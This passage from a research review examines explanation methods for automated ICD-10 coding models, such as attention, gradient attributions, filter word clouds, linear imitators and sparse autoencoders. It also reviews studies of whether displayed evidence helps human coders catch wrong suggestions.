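Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic ICD-10 Coding and Training System*, found the reverse pattern with eight coders in Taiwan. Suggested codes raised the coders' median F1 from 0.832 to 0.922 but saved no time. The software can highlight words by attention weight, but only in a separate tab for training new coders. In the test, the coders received only the predicted codes. *Evaluating real-world deployment of an HL7-CDA-aligned LLM for ICD-10-CM coding* described a 13-week randomized trial from 2026 in which ten certified coders worked faster with a language model's help, with about the same accuracy. That trial measured the effect of the assistance as a whole.

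Two studies came closer to testing the effect of showing evidence. In *MKE-Coder*, You, Liu and colleagues (2025) had two novice and two intermediate coders code the same 100 Chinese hospital records three times, three weeks apart. In one round they used MKE-Coder, which shows supporting passages for each code it suggests. In another they used MSMN, which only suggests codes, and in the remaining round they worked without a model. Two senior coders supplied the correct codes.

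With MKE-Coder, the novices were 6.7% more accurate than with MSMN and 8.7% more accurate than when working alone. The intermediate coders were about 3.3% more accurate with MKE-Coder than with either alternative. Compared with MSMN, MKE-Coder also made the novices 26% faster and the intermediate coders 33% faster. But MKE-Coder's suggested codes were also more accurate in a separate test, at 74% against 69% for MSMN, so the gains could come from the better codes, the passages or both.

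The coders also said the evidence made them trust the system more and tolerate its mistakes better. More trust is useful only if coders accept more correct codes without accepting more wrong ones, but You and colleagues didn't measure this.

The other study, *Optimising the paradigms of human AI collaborative clinical coding*, compared manual coding with two versions of a system called CliniCoCo. The simplified version showed only the predicted codes, while the full version added a heatmap over the text, an adjustable threshold and a search for similar records. Nine coders in a Chinese hospital worked on the same ten records, each using only one of the three setups. Both versions cut the time per case by 30–40%, to about 10–12 minutes. The full version gave higher precision and recall than the simplified one but took slightly longer.

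The heatmap may have contributed to that gain, but so may the other functions. The simplified version also left out the collaborative steps that Gao and colleagues used to prepare the data and train the model, so its predictions may have been worse. With nine people split across three setups, some of the difference could reflect who used which one. The interns who used the full version did worse than the system's own predictions, whereas more experienced coders did better. Interns may not know enough about coding to recognize when a suggestion is wrong, whatever the display highlights.

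A hospital in Taiwan has used highlights in routine work since 2023. Dai, Wang and colleagues (2024) describe its interface in *Evaluating a Natural Language Processing–Driven, AI-Assisted International Classification of Diseases, 10th Revision*. A button in the interface uses attention to highlight key terms. They evaluated how well the models' codes agreed with the coders' on 2,632 cases, but not whether the highlights changed anyone's decision. The system stores the coders' selections and time stamps, so a hospital with such software could test this by showing the highlights for a random half of its cases.

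No controlled study appears to have given coders the same model's suggestions with and without snippets. A good study would include some wrong suggestions and count how often coders accepted them. It could also compare snippets chosen by contribution with snippets chosen by word overlap. If coders did equally well with both, faithfulness would not help them in their daily work, though developers would still need it.

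### Explanations of wrong suggestions

The best evidence on wrong suggestions comes from medical images rather than notes. In a 2023 randomized trial, 457 clinicians in 13 US states judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused patients' acute respiratory failure. They read short case descriptions with laboratory results and chest X-rays. Some clinicians received AI predictions alone, and others also received image-based explanations. Some of the predictions came from a deliberately biased model.

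| What the clinicians saw | Change in accuracy from 73.0% without AI |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with explanations | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with explanations | −9.1 points |

The explanations recovered only about 2 of the 11 points lost because of the biased model. The 95% interval for that improvement ran from −2.7 to 7.2, so the explanations may have had no protective effect.

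*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes a similar result for ordinary predictions. When 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans, their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with AI predictions. It rose to 88.5% when the display also marked the image regions that mattered to the model, but this further increase wasn't significant.

Text may be easier to check than an image. A heatmap on an X-ray marks a region but doesn't show which feature in it affected the prediction, while a snippet such as "family history of diabetes" contains the words that show a diabetes code is wrong. This advantage is lost if the snippet omits a section heading that supplies that context, or if the coder accepts the code without reading the snippet closely.

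How often people follow wrong advice also depends on when they receive it. In a study of pathologists, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's incorrect suggestions, in about 7% of cases. The pathologists seemed reluctant to accept suggestions that contradicted their initial assessment, even correct ones. A coder who sees a suggested code before reading the note has no initial assessment, so may be easier to mislead. *The Anatomy of Evidence* lists over-trust, over-interpretation and aversion to using the algorithm among the risks of explanations in ICD coding.

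### What people can tell from three fragments

*Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification* (Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, 2019) tested explanations of convolutional text classifiers on people. The networks had 150 filters, two to four words wide, followed by max pooling and two further layers. One network classified Amazon reviews as positive or negative, and another sorted scientific abstracts into computer science, mathematics and physics.

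They compared nine ways of choosing the words to show:

- Two baselines picked single words or short phrases at random.
- LIME altered the text 5,000 times and fitted a simple linear model to the resulting predictions.
- LRP passed the output back through the layers and divided it among the words, and DeepLIFT did the same with the difference from the output for a blank text. Each had a version that chose words and one that chose phrases.
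- Grad-CAM-Text multiplied each filter's pooled activation by its gradient, ignoring negative gradients, and used the results to rank phrases.
- The last method trained decision trees to imitate the layers after the pooling and showed the phrases that the trees used.

Grad-CAM-Text is the closest to the contributions described earlier.

In total, 367 crowd workers answered questions about the reviews, and 121 people, mostly graduate students in relevant subjects, answered those about the abstracts. For each task and dataset, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni used 100 texts, half of which the network had misclassified. A confident correct answer earned 1 point and an unsure one 0.5, and wrong answers lost the same amounts. These are the average scores:

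| Method | Better model: reviews | Better model: abstracts | Predicted class: reviews | Predicted class: abstracts | True class: reviews | True class: abstracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 0.02 | −0.11 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Random phrases | 0.02 | −0.12 | 0.12 | 0.29 | −0.01 | 0.02 |
| LIME | −0.02 | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.02 | −0.02 |
| LRP, words | 0.00 | −0.03 | 0.13 | 0.26 | −0.02 | −0.06 |
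| LRP, phrases | −0.07 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.44 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| DeepLIFT, words | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.26 | −0.03 | −0.08 |
| DeepLIFT, phrases | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Grad-CAM-Text | 0.07 | −0.03 | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Decision trees | −0.05 | −0.13 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.10 | −0.11 |

One experiment tested whether people could tell a better model from a worse one. Participants saw the same text twice, once for each of two networks that predicted the same class, with up to three fragments highlighted each time. They had to choose the more reasonable network. The worse network for reviews had trained too briefly (F1 of 0.81, compared with 0.90), and the worse one for abstracts had learned from only a few narrow topics (F1 of 0.85, compared with 0.94).

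On the reviews, no method did significantly better than random words, and participants hardly agreed with each other. On the abstracts, LRP phrases scored 0.24 when both networks were right, which is equivalent to choosing the better network 62% of the time if everyone had answered confidently. When both networks were wrong, the score was −0.01. Participants tended to prefer whichever network had more highlighted text, and some penalized fragments that crossed a sentence boundary. A hospital that compared two coding networks by reading a few of their snippets could easily choose the worse one.

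In the task on justifying a prediction, participants saw only the top three fragments and guessed the class. They scored points for matching the network's prediction, even when that prediction was wrong. All the predictions had a probability above 0.9. LIME, Grad-CAM-Text and the decision trees did well, but LRP and DeepLIFT did poorly when they chose single words. On the abstracts, random phrases did better than both, apparently because a phrase gives more context than a word.

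The good methods also produced convincing fragments when the network was wrong. Grad-CAM-Text scored 0.66 on misclassified reviews and 0.64 on correctly classified ones. LIME scored 0.64 on misclassified texts in both datasets. The plausibility of a fragment therefore gave readers little help in judging whether a prediction was right. A review can contain real praise and still be negative overall, just as a note can contain a convincing phrase for a code that doesn't apply.

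One task tested whether fragments help people with uncertain predictions, those with a probability below 0.7. Participants saw the probabilities and the top three fragments for and against the predicted class, but not the text, and guessed the true class. Most scores were close to zero because people tended to follow the network and half of its predictions were wrong, so gains and losses nearly canceled out. With random words on the reviews, for example, participants scored 0.53 when the network was right and −0.43 when it was wrong.

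LRP phrases did best on the abstracts, at 0.17, but almost all of the improvement came from texts that the network had classified correctly. On the misclassified abstracts they scored −0.26, about the same as random phrases. In one example, though, phrases that poorly justified a wrong prediction helped a participant correct it. The network classified a computer science abstract as physics, and the supporting phrases included "armed bandit settings with" and "derive policy gradients". Because these are machine learning terms, the participant confidently chose computer science, although the network had given it a probability of only 0.07.

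None of these tasks measures faithfulness. Participants may have done poorly at comparing models because the highlights misrepresented the networks, or because three fragments are too few to reveal a fault. Coders have an advantage over these participants in the last two tasks because they can open the note and read on.

### Switching off filters

People did better when they could see many phrases for each filter instead of three fragments from one text. In *FIND*, Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni (2020) drew a word cloud for each filter from the phrases that max pooling had selected in the training texts, with higher-activation phrases shown larger. The networks had 30 filters and one linear layer after the pooling.

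Ten crowd workers chose the class that each filter's word cloud was relevant to. If the majority's answer didn't match the class that the filter's output weights supported, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues switched the filter off by setting those weights to zero. They then retrained the remaining output weights on the original data without changing the filters.

They first tested whether people could judge filters from the clouds. In a network trained on only 500 restaurant reviews, they ranked the filters by the workers' ratings and switched off ten at a time. Macro-F1 fell from 0.732 to 0.676 without the ten best-rated filters and to 0.710 without the middle ten. It rose to 0.743 without the ten worst-rated filters, but that change is small compared with the variation between training runs. In a network for four product categories, removing the best-rated filters again did the most harm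 and removing the worst-rated did the least, although even that lowered accuracy slightly, from 0.829 to 0.821. The workers' ratings were therefore informative about which filters the network needed.

The method also helped a network that had learned the wrong cues. In a classifier that separated Christian from atheist newsgroup posts, many prominent words for atheism were people's names, such as "Keith" and "Schneider". Workers' answers led to switching off about 14 of the 30 filters. Macro-F1 fell from 0.853 to 0.828 on similar posts but rose from 0.731 to 0.799 on web pages about religion, where those names were useless. The situation is similar when a clinical coding network has learned one hospital's habits and is then used at another.

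A sentiment classifier trained on clothing reviews gained much less. Workers rejected six filters, including one for phrases like "my 3 year old", which often appear in happy parents' reviews. Macro-F1 rose only from 0.695 to 0.701 on music reviews, probably because most of the filters were already relevant.

Gender bias was harder to remove. One classifier decided whether a short biography described a surgeon or a nurse, and another detected abusive posts. To measure bias, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues added up how far the error rates for texts mentioning men and for texts mentioning women each differed from the overall rate, so a lower total means less bias.

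| Classifier | Filters off | False-positive gap | False-negative gap | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon or nurse, original | 0 | 0.250 | 0.338 | 0.950 |
| After workers' answers | 11.3 | 0.163 | 0.149 | 0.934 |
| After removing all gendered filters | 12 | 0.118 | 0.085 | 0.933 |
| Abusive posts, original | 0 | 0.232 | 0.212 | 0.783 |
| After workers' answers | 12 | 0.303 | 0.220 | 0.770 |
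| After removing all gendered filters | 18 | 0.205 | 0.184 | 0.743 |

For abusive posts, following the workers' answers made the bias worse. Many filters responded to phrases that were both abusive and about women, such as "these girls are terrible". Workers judged these phrases relevant to abuse, so the filters stayed on. One annotator then rejected every filter whose main phrases mentioned gender, which reduced the bias but also lowered macro-F1 by 4 points. A filter can only be on or off, so turning one off to remove its response to gender also removed its response to abuse. The same problem would arise with a coding filter that responds to both dialysis and black stools.

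The clouds also worked less well for recurrent networks. On the restaurant reviews, switching off the best-rated features of such a network lowered its macro-F1 only from 0.799 to 0.798, while switching off the middle group lowered it to 0.785. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues suspect that their clouds didn't accurately show what those features did. In a max-pooling network, by contrast, the selected phrase is exactly what produced the activation.

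These experiments are good evidence that displays of convolutional filters contain usable information, but applying the method to ICD coding would take more than reading the word clouds. Each CAML filter serves many codes, so switching one off would usually do more harm than good. A developer could instead set the weight that links one filter to one code to zero. There are 446,100 such weights, so it would make sense to start with codes that coders often reject. Even with that weight at zero, the filter would still influence which positions receive attention for that code.

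Word clouds from clinical notes may also expose patient details to whoever reviews them. Retraining on the same notes can undo a correction. If a developer switches off a filter that responds to "metformin" and another filter also responds to it, the retrained network may rely on the other one. To check for this, the developer can delete "metformin" from some test notes after retraining and see whether the probability of diabetes still falls.

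## Which other methods explain code predictions, and are they more faithful?

Newer coding models are mostly transformers, so a position's contribution to the score no longer comes from a specific window of words. Researchers have tried measuring how sensitive the output is to each input word (gradient methods), approximating the model with a simpler one, splitting its internal vectors into learned features, and asking a language model for supporting text. Gradient methods have had the most thorough faithfulness tests on a coding model, and the best of them was modestly more faithful than attention.

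### Gradients combined with attention

Input × gradient multiplies each number in a word's embedding by the output's gradient with respect to that number, then takes the length of the resulting vector as the word's importance. In *An Unsupervised Approach to Achieve Supervised-Level Explainability in Healthcare Records*, Edin, Borgholt and colleagues (2024) tested this and other methods on a modified PLM-ICD. They trained the model ten times with different random seeds and explained its predictions on the 61 MDACE test summaries.

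Attention and input × gradient often disagreed but rarely made the same mistakes, so Edin and colleagues multiplied them and called the product AttInGrad:

$$\text{AttInGrad}_{\ell,n} = \alpha_{\ell,n}\,\Big\lVert x_n \odot \frac{\partial \hat{y}_\ell}{\partial x_n}\Big\rVert_2$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies two vectors element by element. The table shows averages and standard deviations over the ten runs for the model with ordinary training. Token F1 is in percent. Comprehensiveness is the average relative fall in a code's probability as up to 100 top-ranked tokens are masked, and sufficiency is the fall when only those tokens are kept. A rise in probability counts as zero.

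| Method | Token F1 | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.4 ± 0.1 | 0.03 ± 0.02 | 0.92 ± 0.08 |
| Attention | 36.6 ± 5.3 | 0.82 ± 0.08 | 0.29 ± 0.07 |
| Attention × gradient | 34.8 ± 5.0 | 0.77 ± 0.07 | 0.28 ± 0.06 |
| Attention combined across all layers | 3.1 ± 0.2 | 0.39 ± 0.02 | 0.47 ± 0.08 |
| Input × gradient | 31.6 ± 1.2 | 0.75 ± 0.01 | 0.17 ± 0.03 |
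| Integrated gradients | 31.9 ± 3.2 | 0.74 ± 0.02 | 0.19 ± 0.04 |
| DeepLIFT | 31.2 ± 1.5 | 0.76 ± 0.02 | 0.18 ± 0.03 |
| AttInGrad | 41.5 ± 3.2 | 0.86 ± 0.04 | 0.22 ± 0.05 |

AttInGrad beat attention on all three measures. It also left 3% of codes without highlighted text, compared with 21% for attention. But the pure gradient methods had better sufficiency, so which method is most faithful depends on the measure.

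AttInGrad multiplies a word's attention weight by its input × gradient value, so a word with a large gradient can still rank low if it gets little attention. Suppose "hyponatremia" has an attention weight of 0.01 and an input × gradient value of 5.0, while the comma after it has 0.60 and 0.2. AttInGrad then gives the comma 0.12 and the diagnosis 0.05. This may be why AttInGrad has worse sufficiency than the gradient methods.

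Attention in this model often falls on punctuation. Tokens without letters or digits make up 32% of the test notes but only 6% of what the coders marked, and they were often among the five tokens with the most attention. The more often this happened in a training run, the lower attention's F1 (correlation −0.89) and comprehensiveness (−0.86) were. Edin and colleagues suspect that the transformer stores information about the surrounding text at these positions. The loss doesn't depend on where the information is stored, so its location can change from run to run.

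Setting the scores of all punctuation tokens to zero raised attention's F1 from 36.5 to 40.2 and AttInGrad's from 41.5 to 42.4. More than half of AttInGrad's original F1 lead over attention therefore came from ranking punctuation lower. This problem is more limited in CAML because its filters can't move information about a word beyond the ten-word windows that contain it.

The attention × gradient result is a reason for caution about using contributions outside convolutional networks. In CAML, the signed product of attention and gradient is exactly a position's contribution to the score. In this transformer, the product did slightly worse than attention alone on F1 and comprehensiveness. It isn't an exact contribution here because Edin and colleagues used the gradient's absolute value and the model rescales its vectors before the output layer.

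For a max-pooling network with ReLU filters and one linear output layer, input × gradient can be exact. If one adds up the products instead of taking their length, word $n$ gets

$$x_n \cdot \frac{\partial s_\ell}{\partial x_n} = \sum_{j\,:\,a_j \le n < a_j+k} \beta_{\ell,j}\,\big(w_{j,\,n-a_j} \cdot x_n\big)$$

where the sum covers the filters whose winning window includes the word and whose maximum is above zero. This is the word's contribution to the score, leaving aside the filters' constants.

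### Masking words one at a time

Occlusion masks one word and measures the change in the output. LIME and KernelSHAP mask random sets of words and fit a linear model to the results. Edin and colleagues needed about 45 minutes on a fast graphics processor to explain a single note with LIME or KernelSHAP, so they tested the three methods on only one of the ten trained copies of the model and measured only plausibility. Token F1 was 36.1 for LIME, 32.9 for occlusion and 21.5 for KernelSHAP, compared with 38.3 for attention and 39.9 for AttInGrad on the same copy. It remains unknown whether the three methods are more faithful on coding models.

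The computation that occlusion requires is much less of an obstacle for a network like CAML, because masking one word changes only the ten windows that contain it. Masking each word of a 1,500-word note in turn means recomputing 15,000 windows, about as many as ten complete notes contain. Occlusion would still miss evidence that is repeated elsewhere in the note.

### Training the model to ignore irrelevant words

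Edin and colleagues also changed the model itself through robustness training, which makes predictions less sensitive to small changes in the input. They hoped this would stop the model from relying on irrelevant words. One version penalized large gradients with respect to the embeddings. Another found the small amount of noise in the embeddings that raised the loss most, and trained the model on the noisy notes as well as the originals. The third, token masking, hid about 90% of a note's tokens and trained the model to give the same output from the rest.

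| Training | Token F1, input × gradient | Token F1, AttInGrad |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 31.6 ± 1.2 | 41.5 ± 3.2 |
| Gradient penalty | 33.0 ± 0.7 | 41.2 ± 4.0 |
| Noisy embeddings | 31.4 ± 1.4 | 39.3 ± 7.1 |
| Token masking | 33.1 ± 1.4 | 41.9 ± 3.4 |

The gradient penalty and token masking made the gradient explanations slightly more plausible, a difference that chance would not easily explain over ten runs. AttInGrad's explanations hardly improved. Every version predicted the codes equally well, with a micro-F1 of about 0.68.

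The reason the explanations changed is unknown. If the robust models relied on fewer words, their importance scores should concentrate on fewer tokens. Edin and colleagues measured this with entropy, which is lower for more concentrated scores, and found almost no difference (0.73 to 0.74 for all versions they compared). They consider the test inconclusive because other differences in the scores could have hidden the effect. Checking directly which words the models used would require an explanation method already known to be faithful, which is what the study aimed to develop.

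The experiment does help show what supervised attention changes in a model. This method trains the model's attention to focus on the words that coders marked. It raised the F1 of attention explanations from 36.6 to 42.2, but the F1 of input × gradient explanations rose only from 31.6 to 32.0. If the model had started to rely more on the marked words, both scores should have risen noticeably. Edin and colleagues therefore think that supervision mostly corrects the attention weights without changing the model's underlying logic. AttInGrad with token masking reached 41.9, close to the score of supervised attention, without using any marks.

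They also point out that supervised attention has a sufficiency score of 0.42, more than twice the 0.18 of AttInGrad with token masking. These scores come from two different models, and in the same article they criticize earlier robustness research for comparing models by deletion scores.

*The Anatomy of Evidence*, a later analysis of the released models, grouped the explanations from all 50 trained copies by length. Models were more likely to have missed a code when they highlighted only a few words for it than when they highlighted many, so a short explanation may be a warning sign. The length of the coders' own evidence made little difference.

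### Linear models that imitate the network

Wood-Doughty and colleagues measured the faithfulness of explanations in 2021, although they defined it as agreement between two models' outputs and didn't remove any words. Li and colleagues also credit a 2022 study by van Aken and colleagues with evaluating faithfulness. Edin and colleagues' claim that no earlier study of automated coding had assessed the faithfulness of its explanations is therefore too strong.

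In *Model Distillation for Faithful Explanations of Medical Code Predictions*, Wood-Doughty, Cachola and Dredze (2022) extended that work to three networks. DR-CAML is CAML trained with code descriptions, HAN is a recurrent network with attention to words and sentences, and TransICD is a transformer that predicts only the 50 most common codes. They ran each network on MIMIC-III notes and recorded its probabilities. For every code, they then trained a linear regression to predict the logarithm of the network's probability from the words in the note, ignoring word order and without using the hospital's codes. The explanatory snippet is built around the four-word window with the highest average regression weight.

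The faithfulness test compared the two models' outputs on notes that neither had trained on. It included a logistic regression trained on the hospital's codes rather than the network's outputs.

| Network | Micro-AUC, imitator | Micro-AUC, logistic regression | Micro-F1, imitator | Micro-F1, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR-CAML | 0.995 | 0.936 | 0.416 | 0.353 |
| HAN | 0.997 | 0.994 | 0.454 | 0.511 |
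| TransICD | 0.960 | 0.927 | 0.592 | 0.580 |

The HAN row raises a doubt about this definition of faithfulness. By micro-F1, a model trained without reference to HAN matched HAN's outputs better than the model trained to imitate them. Evidently, two models can produce similar outputs just because they were trained on the same task with the same notes.

The DR-CAML imitator looks better on rank correlation, which compares the order of the probabilities. The 2022 article reports a Spearman correlation of 0.794 and a Pearson correlation of 0.498, while the 2021 version swaps the two numbers. The 2022 version is probably right, because both versions report a Kendall rank correlation of 0.608, and Kendall's measure is usually lower than Spearman's.

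Even an imitator that matched all the network's outputs could rely on different words. Suppose "diabetes" and "metformin" always occur together in the notes. An imitator that gives "diabetes" a weight of 2 and "metformin" a weight of 0 produces the same outputs as one with those weights swapped. The penalty that Wood-Doughty and colleagues used to keep the weights small, which adds up their absolute values, doesn't favor either imitator. Their outputs differ only on notes that contain only one of the words. A stricter test would delete "metformin" from some notes and check whether the outputs of the network and its imitator change in the same way.

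The imitator also can't use context. It gives "pneumonia" the same weight in "no pneumonia" as in "severe pneumonia", whereas a convolutional filter can respond differently to the two phrases.

In some printed examples, the two models' snippets are nearly the same, such as a passage about a "large mucus plug" for a foreign body in the bronchus. In others they differ. For a major depression code, DR-CAML selected a passage with the word "depression", while the imitator selected one about the patient's evaluation by psychiatry. Wood-Doughty and colleagues suggest checking that both models agree on a prediction before using the imitator to explain it. This check doesn't detect cases where the models agree for different reasons.

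The researchers had no new human ratings of plausibility, so they trained a small classifier on the ratings from the original CAML study to predict the physician's ratings. It was right 67% of the time. It labeled as plausible 52 of 99 snippets from the imitator and 48 from DR-CAML. Once the researchers allowed for the classifier's uncertainty, the methods were "essentially indistinguishable". In the 2021 version of the paper, the imitator scored 65, a significant lead.

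The old ratings also help clarify whether the "informative" column in CAML's published results includes "highly informative" snippets. The two categories together made up about 45% of the old ratings, close to the column's average, so it probably does. If so, the physician rejected more than half of CAML's snippets.

### Learned features as an alternative to filters

Dictionary learning looks for units of meaning inside a model's vectors. A sparse autoencoder, a small extra network, rewrites each vector $x$ as a sum of learned directions $h_i$:

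$$x \approx b_d + \sum_i f_i\, h_i$$

Training a sparse autoencoder keeps most of its feature activations $f_i$ at zero, in the hope that each active feature stands for a single concept. In *Beyond Label Attention*, Wu, Wu and Sun (2024) trained one with 6,144 features on the token vectors of PLM-ICD. To link a feature to codes, they subtracted its contribution, $f_i h_i$, from a token's vector and recorded which codes' probabilities fell. Their system, AutoCodeDL, finds the tokens with the most attention and then lists the features active in those tokens.

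This could explain some highlights that look like mistakes. For example, attention highlighted the word "and" for a code for wound infection after surgery. The vector at "and" activated a feature related to failed wound healing, so the model may have stored the relevant information there. Edin and colleagues suspected that information is also stored at punctuation.

In some respects, these features are better candidates for units of meaning than convolutional filters. They far outnumber CAML's 50 filters, and their training discourages overlap. One feature's top examples all refer to atrial fibrillation, whether the doctor wrote "atrial fibrillation", "afib" or "a fib". But another feature mixes stomach emptying with collapsed lungs, and some have no recognizable theme.

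Filters have the advantage that the network itself uses them and that each activation comes from a known window of words. AutoCodeDL's features come from a separate model that only approximately reproduces the vectors. A feature active at "and" also doesn't show which words in the note the information came from.

The ablation results are weaker than they first appear because the features were hardly more specific to the code than the tokens themselves. Removing the features at highlighted tokens lowered the top code's probability by 0.837 on average and changed the other codes' probabilities by a total of 2.568. The corresponding figures for removing the whole tokens were 0.834 and 2.640.

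Wu and colleagues also tested 12,891 highlighted stop words, which are common words like "and". With AutoCodeDL, the right code was among the ten codes most closely linked to one of the active features for 91% of these words. The figure was 61% for the best alternative, which uses the vector's own dimensions as features. But the test counted up to 3.5% of the features as highly active, which is up to 215 features for AutoCodeDL and only about 27 of the vector's 768 dimensions. AutoCodeDL may therefore have had more chances to include the right code.

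To test sufficiency, Wu and colleagues replaced token vectors with single feature directions, scaled by their activations. The top code's probability fell by 0.143, but it didn't fall at all when the directions came from a randomly initialized encoder. They acknowledge that this raises questions about what the vectors contain. If a prediction survives such a replacement, that doesn't prove the feature's label is right.

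Two medical experts saw four of a feature's top examples mixed with one unrelated example and tried to identify the unrelated one. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. The experts succeeded for 49% or 56% of the learned features, depending on the type of autoencoder, compared with 41–45% for the alternatives.

Wu, Wu and Sun (2024), in *DILA*, built the features into the model. A matrix $A$ links every feature to every code and determines the attention:

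$$\alpha_{\ell,n} = \frac{\exp\big(\sum_i f_{n,i}\,A_{i,\ell}\big)}{\sum_m \exp\big(\sum_i f_{m,i}\,A_{i,\ell}\big)}$$

The matrix shows exactly how the features determine where the model attends. The model still computes the score from the ordinary vectors at those positions, so the matrix explains only part of the prediction.

In the odd-one-out test, two experts succeeded for 67% and 69% of DILA's features, compared with 43% and 42% of the units in PLM-ICD's attention layer. The same test would be easy to run on CAML's filters.

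Wu and colleagues also removed the matrix weights that linked a note's active features to its top code. The code's probability fell by 0.954 on average, and no other code's probability changed. Each code has its own column in the matrix, so changing one column can't affect another code, though they present the result as evidence of a very precise explanation. Changing one code's attention vector $u_\ell$ in CAML would also leave the other codes unchanged.

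More usefully, the matrix exposes wrong links, such as one between athlete's foot and ovarian cancer. For a code for injecting a platelet inhibitor, Wu and colleagues removed the weights of irrelevant features, including one for trisomy disorders. False positives fell from 164 to 158, but false negatives rose from 66 to 68, so removing the wrong links improved the predictions only slightly.

No later study appears to have repeated these experiments on ICD coding, but related work identifies a problem that would apply there. *Glyph* (2026), which applies sparse autoencoders to models of clinical images, reports and laboratory data, warns that standard versions tend to learn only narrow features and neglect broader concepts. A coding system could likewise learn separate features for several kinds of heart failure but none for heart failure in general. *Glyph* tests nested dictionaries of several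 sizes as a remedy.

*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examines whether separate training runs find the same features, and treats this consistency as a minimum requirement for high-stakes uses. Hu and Teng's narrow network failed on different codes after they reshuffled its training notes, so filters aren't stable either. If a "wound healing" feature disappeared when a developer retrained the autoencoder, it would be hard to present that feature as a fact about the coding model, which hadn't changed.

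### Passages chosen by a language model

A language model can justify a code because the note often contains good evidence for it. In Li and colleagues' setup, the language model receives the note and the code, but nothing from inside the network that predicted the code. If one network relied on "diabetes mellitus" and another on "metformin", the language model would receive the same input for both, so its passage is a separate assessment of the evidence for the code and doesn't show which words either network used.

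Li and colleagues tested faithfulness only for attention. They measured agreement with human marks for the language models' passages and for passages found by matching disease names, such as "T2DM" for type 2 diabetes. Both kinds of passage are independent of the network. The language models didn't always copy the text exactly, so Li and colleagues needed an extra procedure to match their passages to the note.

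Gemini's passages for about 122,000 MIMIC-IV notes have been released. A direct test would mask these passages in PLM-ICD's input and compare the fall in each code's probability with the fall after masking AttInGrad's top tokens. A large fall would show that PLM-ICD's prediction depended on words in the passage, even though Gemini chose the passage without access to PLM-ICD.

The link between explanation and prediction is closer when a model proposes a code by labeling a passage with it, as one of Li and colleagues' models does. The passage is then part of the prediction, though why it received that label can still be unclear. When a language model assigns codes and quotes passages to support them, those quotations also need to be tested for faithfulness.

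### What each method reads and what researchers have tested

| Method | What it reads | What is exact | Tests on coding models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | The network's attention layer | The weights themselves, but not their effect on the score | Human ratings, overlap with marks, deletion |
| Window contributions | Activations, output weights and any attention weights | The division of the score among windows in CAML or a simple max-pooling network | Apparently no direct comparison with attention in CAML |
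| Input × gradient and AttInGrad | Gradients at the embeddings; AttInGrad adds attention | Word contributions, but only for signed input × gradient in a simple max-pooling network | Overlap and masking, ten runs of one transformer |
| Occlusion, LIME, KernelSHAP | Outputs for altered notes | For occlusion, the effect of masking one word | Overlap only, one run |
| Linear imitator | The network's outputs for ordinary notes | The imitator's own score | Agreement of outputs, simulated physician ratings |
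| AutoCodeDL | Token vectors and attention | The effect of subtracting a feature, but not the feature's meaning | Ablation, odd-one-out test with two experts |
| DILA | Features inside the attention layer | How features determine attention | Ablation, odd-one-out test, a small editing trial |
| Language model's passage | The note and the code | The wording, if it matches the note | Overlap with marks; no test of what the coding network used |
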